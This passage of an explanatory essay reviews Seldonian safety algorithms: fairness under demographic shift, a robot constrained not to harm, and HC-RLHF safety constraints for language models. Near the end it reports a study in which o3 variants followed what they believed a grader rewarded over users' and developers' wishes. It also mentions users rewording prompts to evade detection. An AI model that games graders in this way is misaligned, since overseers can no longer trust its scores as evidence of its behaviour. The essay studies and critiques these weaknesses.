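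A change in population can push an algorithm past its safety limit even when every record is accurate. Suppose the hospital's alarm gives false alarms for 10% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients. At the hospital where it was trained, a fifth of patients are over 65, so the overall rate is 12%, below the limit of 15%. At another hospital, where three fifths are over 65, the rate is 16%, above the limit.

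Thomas's group addressed this problem for fairness constraints in the 2022 paper *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Its algorithms, called Shifty, can work with a range for each group's share of the future population, and they return a solution only if it passes their fairness test for every mix within those ranges. If the same method were applied to the alarm and the user expected 10% to 40% of patients to be over 65, the highest false alarm rate would be 14%, ignoring the margin for error, which is acceptable. The guarantee would not cover the hospital where 60% of patients are over 65, because that share is outside the range.

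Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the Shifty experiments with the original code. Their results supported the claim that Shifty keeps its fairness guarantee when the population changes, but they could not confirm that it does so without losing accuracy. Shifty is a more complete success than Panacea, because a hospital or university can often estimate the future mix of groups from public statistics or past admissions. The hospital or university still has to make that estimate and notice when the population moves outside the estimated range.

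### Whether the experts can leave

Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive care doctor and MIT research scientist, helped develop an AI program for treating sepsis. He told the Los Angeles Times that machine learning experts should stay involved throughout, not only at the design stage, so that they can see when an algorithm is behaving badly and fix it. "There's just no way around that," he said. He also wanted doctors, nurses and pharmacists to take a more active part in developing the algorithms they rely on.

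Three months later, Thomas made a similar point to Congress, saying that no algorithm is a "silver bullet" for bias and that a fair system may need attention specific to its use at every stage, from collecting the data to monitoring the finished system. He and Celi still differ over who should provide that attention. Thomas wants a hospital to be able to control an algorithm without knowing in detail how it works, while Celi expects the hospital to need someone who does know.

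Celi has the better case on data quality. Ozisik and Thomas themselves mention a sepsis system trained on data from doctors' handwritten notes, which are hard for software to read when they are incomplete or badly written. Clinicians can best judge what the notes leave out, and someone who understands the algorithm has to use their judgment to set a limit on the number of bad records. Ozisik and Thomas also write that a mathematical guarantee does not replace medical oversight of diabetes treatment.

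But Thomas's remedy would still be useful alongside Celi's. An expert who stays at the hospital could use a built-in safety test to check repairs. A small clinic may not be able to hire such an expert, and its realistic alternative to a Seldonian algorithm may be a standard one that nobody monitors.

The algorithm would not catch some failures, and neither would an expert who monitored only the algorithm. Ghani argued that people can make biased decisions based on fair predictions, and that the reverse is also possible. In preliminary work with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, his team found that combining a potentially biased algorithm with help tailored to the people it identified could lead to equitable results across racial groups.

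Kearns told the hearing that studies had found women sometimes see fewer Google advertisements for science and technology, even when the model that predicts who will click is not the cause. Advertising space is auctioned, and other advertisers are willing to pay more to reach women. Constraining the click predictions would not close that gap. The company might close it by constraining who sees the advertisements, but someone there would have to know how the auction works to think of that.

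## Asimov, obedience and AI safety

Thomas took the name "Seldonian" from Isaac Asimov, who is best known for stories about robots that follow Three Laws. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

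Hari Seldon is a mathematician, not a robot builder, who predicts the fall of a galactic empire and plans to shorten the ensuing dark age from as much as thirty thousand years to one thousand. In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing him. He lives in a universe where the Three Laws, which they call "non-probabilistic", failed to control how machines behaved, and he solved a problem that would probably have needed probabilistic constraints. In the *Science* paper, they described him only as "a fictional character".

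The name also fits because a behavioral constraint on an average does not guarantee anything for an individual, just as Seldon's methods work on huge populations and cannot predict what any one person will do.

### A robot that must not harm anyone

Both papers include an example in which someone uses reinforcement learning to build a robot controlled by a neural network and wants it to follow the First Law. The permitted solutions, $\Theta$, are networks with the same structure but different weights, which make the robot behave differently. The user would like to remove every dangerous network from $\Theta$ but cannot tell which ones are dangerous.

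The user could instead subtract a penalty from the objective whenever the robot harms someone. Thomas and colleagues answer that most reinforcement learning algorithms cannot guarantee finding the best solution from a limited amount of data. The algorithm may therefore return a network that harms people, even though the penalty makes that network a poor choice. Raising the penalty does not solve this, because the harm may not occur during testing. If a network would injure someone on one day in 1,000 and is tested for 200 days, there is an 82% chance that nobody gets hurt during the test. The penalty, whatever its size, would then not affect the network's score.

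An older method, chance-constrained programming, requires only that harm be unlikely. But users have to supply the probability of each environment the robot might face, and they seldom know these probabilities.

Thomas's group suggests on UMass Amherst's AI Safety website that the user of a Seldonian algorithm would only have to recognize harm in logs or simulations.

That is much more reasonable to ask of a user, but it doesn't guarantee obedience to the First Law. The user has to replace "never" with a numerical limit, and a lower limit requires more data. If the limit is an injury on one day in 1,000 and δ is 5%, even the most efficient test needs about 3,000 days without an injury. A test that uses Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million. Few people would accept an unproven robot among them for that long, so most of the data would have to come from a simulator. The guarantee would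 then apply to the simulated robot, and to the real one only if the simulator is accurate.

### Why Thomas does not ask for certainty

Thomas's group writes that an algorithm that needed certainty would be "paralyzed with indecision", because it could never be sure it would cause no harm. This follows from the safety test, where the margin in Hoeffding's inequality contains $\ln(1/\delta)$, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. When δ is zero, the algorithm always returns No Solution Found, however much data it has.

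Asimov's First Law also covers harm through inaction, so a robot could break it by standing still. Thomas's framework has no equivalent rule, since it defines No Solution Found as an acceptable output.

The argument against certainty applies to what an algorithm can learn from data, but engineers can sometimes get certainty in other ways. A manufacturer can give a robot motors too weak to injure anyone, or build an insulin pump that physically cannot exceed a maximum dose. Thomas and colleagues accept that control engineers who understand a system in detail can keep it out of a known set of unsafe states, in some cases with certainty. The person with that understanding is usually the one building the robot or pump, whom Thomas calls the user.

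### What obedience leaves open

Despite the borrowed name, Thomas's group says that AI safety is not a problem for science fiction or the distant future, and its website gives loans, jobs, prison sentences and intensive care as examples. But both papers cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on the risk of catastrophic harm. Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control. A safety test, however, has to estimate how often a harm occurs, and nobody can collect a sample of catastrophes that would happen only once, so the framework is much better suited to harms common enough to count.

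The group's stated aim is to make algorithms "obedient". A user, even one who can't program, should be able to tell an algorithm which behaviors are dangerous or racist, and the algorithm should avoid them. This is close to Asimov's Second Law, but Asimov ranked the First Law above it, so his robots had to refuse harmful orders. Thomas's framework has no equivalent of the First Law, so any ban on harming people has to come from the user.

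Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude the problem of giving machines morality or human-like values, for which they cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also exclude behavior that the user never considered, for which they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. One example in that paper is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and nobody told it to protect the vase.

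The insulin experiment had a similar gap, since its constraint did not cover high blood sugar. The researchers noticed the gap because they measured high blood sugar anyway. In Asimov's fiction, by contrast, Seldon's plan broke down when a mutant appeared whose powers he had not allowed for in his equations.

A cautious user who lists every harm that comes to mind still faces risks that add up across constraints, as they do across repeated runs. If each of ten constraints has a 5% chance of being broken, the chance that the algorithm breaks at least one could be as high as 50%. The list would also omit any harm the user had not thought of.

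An instruction can also be harmful in itself. A lender who wanted to keep out an ethnic group could type an expression that limits the group's approval rate to 10%. The algorithm would enforce this limit as reliably as a fair one, because nothing in the mathematics distinguishes them. A company could also choose a definition of fairness that its current practice already meets and advertise the guarantee.

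I would not count this as a decisive objection to obedience.

Thomas's group leaves moral judgment with people. A machine that overruled its user would need values that somebody else had chosen, and it might overrule good instructions as well as bad ones. A written constraint is also easier to audit, because an auditor could read the lender's 10% limit but would find only weights in a model that had learned the same prejudice from old records.

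### Language models

Thomas and five other researchers extended the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025). They started from the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that get a high reward. A single score often has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with a crime.

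The new method, HC-RLHF, uses two scores. A reward model learns from people's judgments of which answer is more helpful, and a cost model learns from their judgments of which is more harmful. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, also separates the two, and trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a threshold, $\tau$ (tau). HC-RLHF makes this constraint deliberately pessimistic during training:

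$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau.$$

The multiplier $K$ grows as δ or the amount of data shrinks. The extra margin makes the trained language model more likely to pass the safety test that follows. In that test, the cost model scores the language model's answers to new prompts. If the language model fails, the developers may go back to the model they started with.

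Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, using 1,000 training examples and a δ of 0.1, which means the chance of returning an unsafe model should be at most 10%. The algorithm returned no unsafe models in 30 trials. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, so 30 trials were barely enough to support the guarantee. The trials were also less independent than 30 fresh samples would be, because the researchers resampled the training sets from the same data. Every candidate model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects unsafe ones.

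A second experiment used a larger model, Llama3.2-3B, and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF in one trial at each of five thresholds. Lower thresholds are stricter.

| Threshold, τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial cannot establish a failure rate, but the pattern is plausible because HC-RLHF targets a level below the limit, while Safe RLHF targets the limit itself. HC-RLHF's extra caution did not seem to make its answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF more helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF more harmless on 29.

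It is hard to say what a threshold of −9 means, however. The cost model learns only from comparisons, using the formula

$$\Pr(\text{people find answer 1 more harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_1-C_2)}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two answers. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every cost would change none of the predictions. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push harmful answers' costs up and harmless answers' costs down, but HC-RLHF leaves them out. A hospital manager can understand a 15% limit on false alarms. To understand a limit of −9, the manager would have to read many answers alongside their scores. Thomas's framework was supposed to spare users this kind of work when it replaced the penalty weight λ with a limit in familiar units.

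The limit also applies to the average cost. If 99 of 100 answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −4.75, which is within a limit of −4.

A more serious problem is that the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the safety test. Testing with new prompts therefore cannot reveal the cost model's mistakes, although it can reveal that a language model behaves well only on familiar prompts. If the cost model gives a low cost to dangerous advice in polite language, training can encourage such advice and the test will count it as safe. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training increasingly followed what they believed a grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted something else. A good score from a grader is weak evidence of how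 such a model will behave when the grader is absent or wrong.

The guarantee also requires that the prompts people send after training resemble those used in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may reword requests to evade detection. Unlike a hospital estimating its future mix of patients, a chatbot's developer faces people who search for prompts that make the chatbot fail and who can share those prompts with thousands of others in a day.

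### When one laboratory does both jobs

The researchers in these experiments were both the algorithm's designers and its users. They invented it, trained the cost model, chose δ and the thresholds, and ran the safety test. A company that develops its own training methods and language models is in the same position.

Thomas wants to shift the burden mainly because users may not be experts in machine learning, but that reason does not apply to such a company. Its customers often lack that expertise, but most get a finished model and cannot set $g$ or δ. A hospital can tell a chatbot never to recommend a drug dose, but it has no guarantee that the chatbot will comply. To give customers the control Thomas wants users to have, the company would need to let them define a constraint and then test the model against it for their application.

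Combining the roles also removes a useful separation. In Thomas's framework, the designer builds a test without knowing what the user will forbid, which makes it hard to tailor the test to a convenient definition. A laboratory that does both jobs decides what counts as harm, trains the model that measures it and picks the acceptable failure rate, while it has a product to release. It could restore some separation by having outsiders write the constraint and keep the test prompts secret until training is over.

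### Thomas's current research

Thomas now works mainly on whether and how AI systems might have experiences. According to his UMass Amherst profile, he studies the mathematical relationship between physical systems, computation, experience and valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels. He also continues to work on safety in reinforcement learning, and the profile lists Seldonian algorithms among his earlier work. He directs the Computational Minds and Agent Well-Being Laboratory, where one of the two research questions is how to design AI systems that achieve their goals while optimizing for their own well-being.

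In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI systems might have experiences such as pain or pleasure, and looks for ways to improve those experiences while also considering performance. He calls the subject speculative. A sensible measure of the quality of these experiences is hard to find. In slides for a talk on the same work, Thomas considers the idea that a system feels better when it receives more reward. A programmer could add 100 to every reward and subtract it again wherever the algorithm uses the reward. The system would behave exactly as before, but by this measure it would be much happier. Thomas wants a measure that such relabeling cannot change. He has found some candidates, including one based on how strongly learning reinforces the system's behavior, but considers none of them satisfactory.
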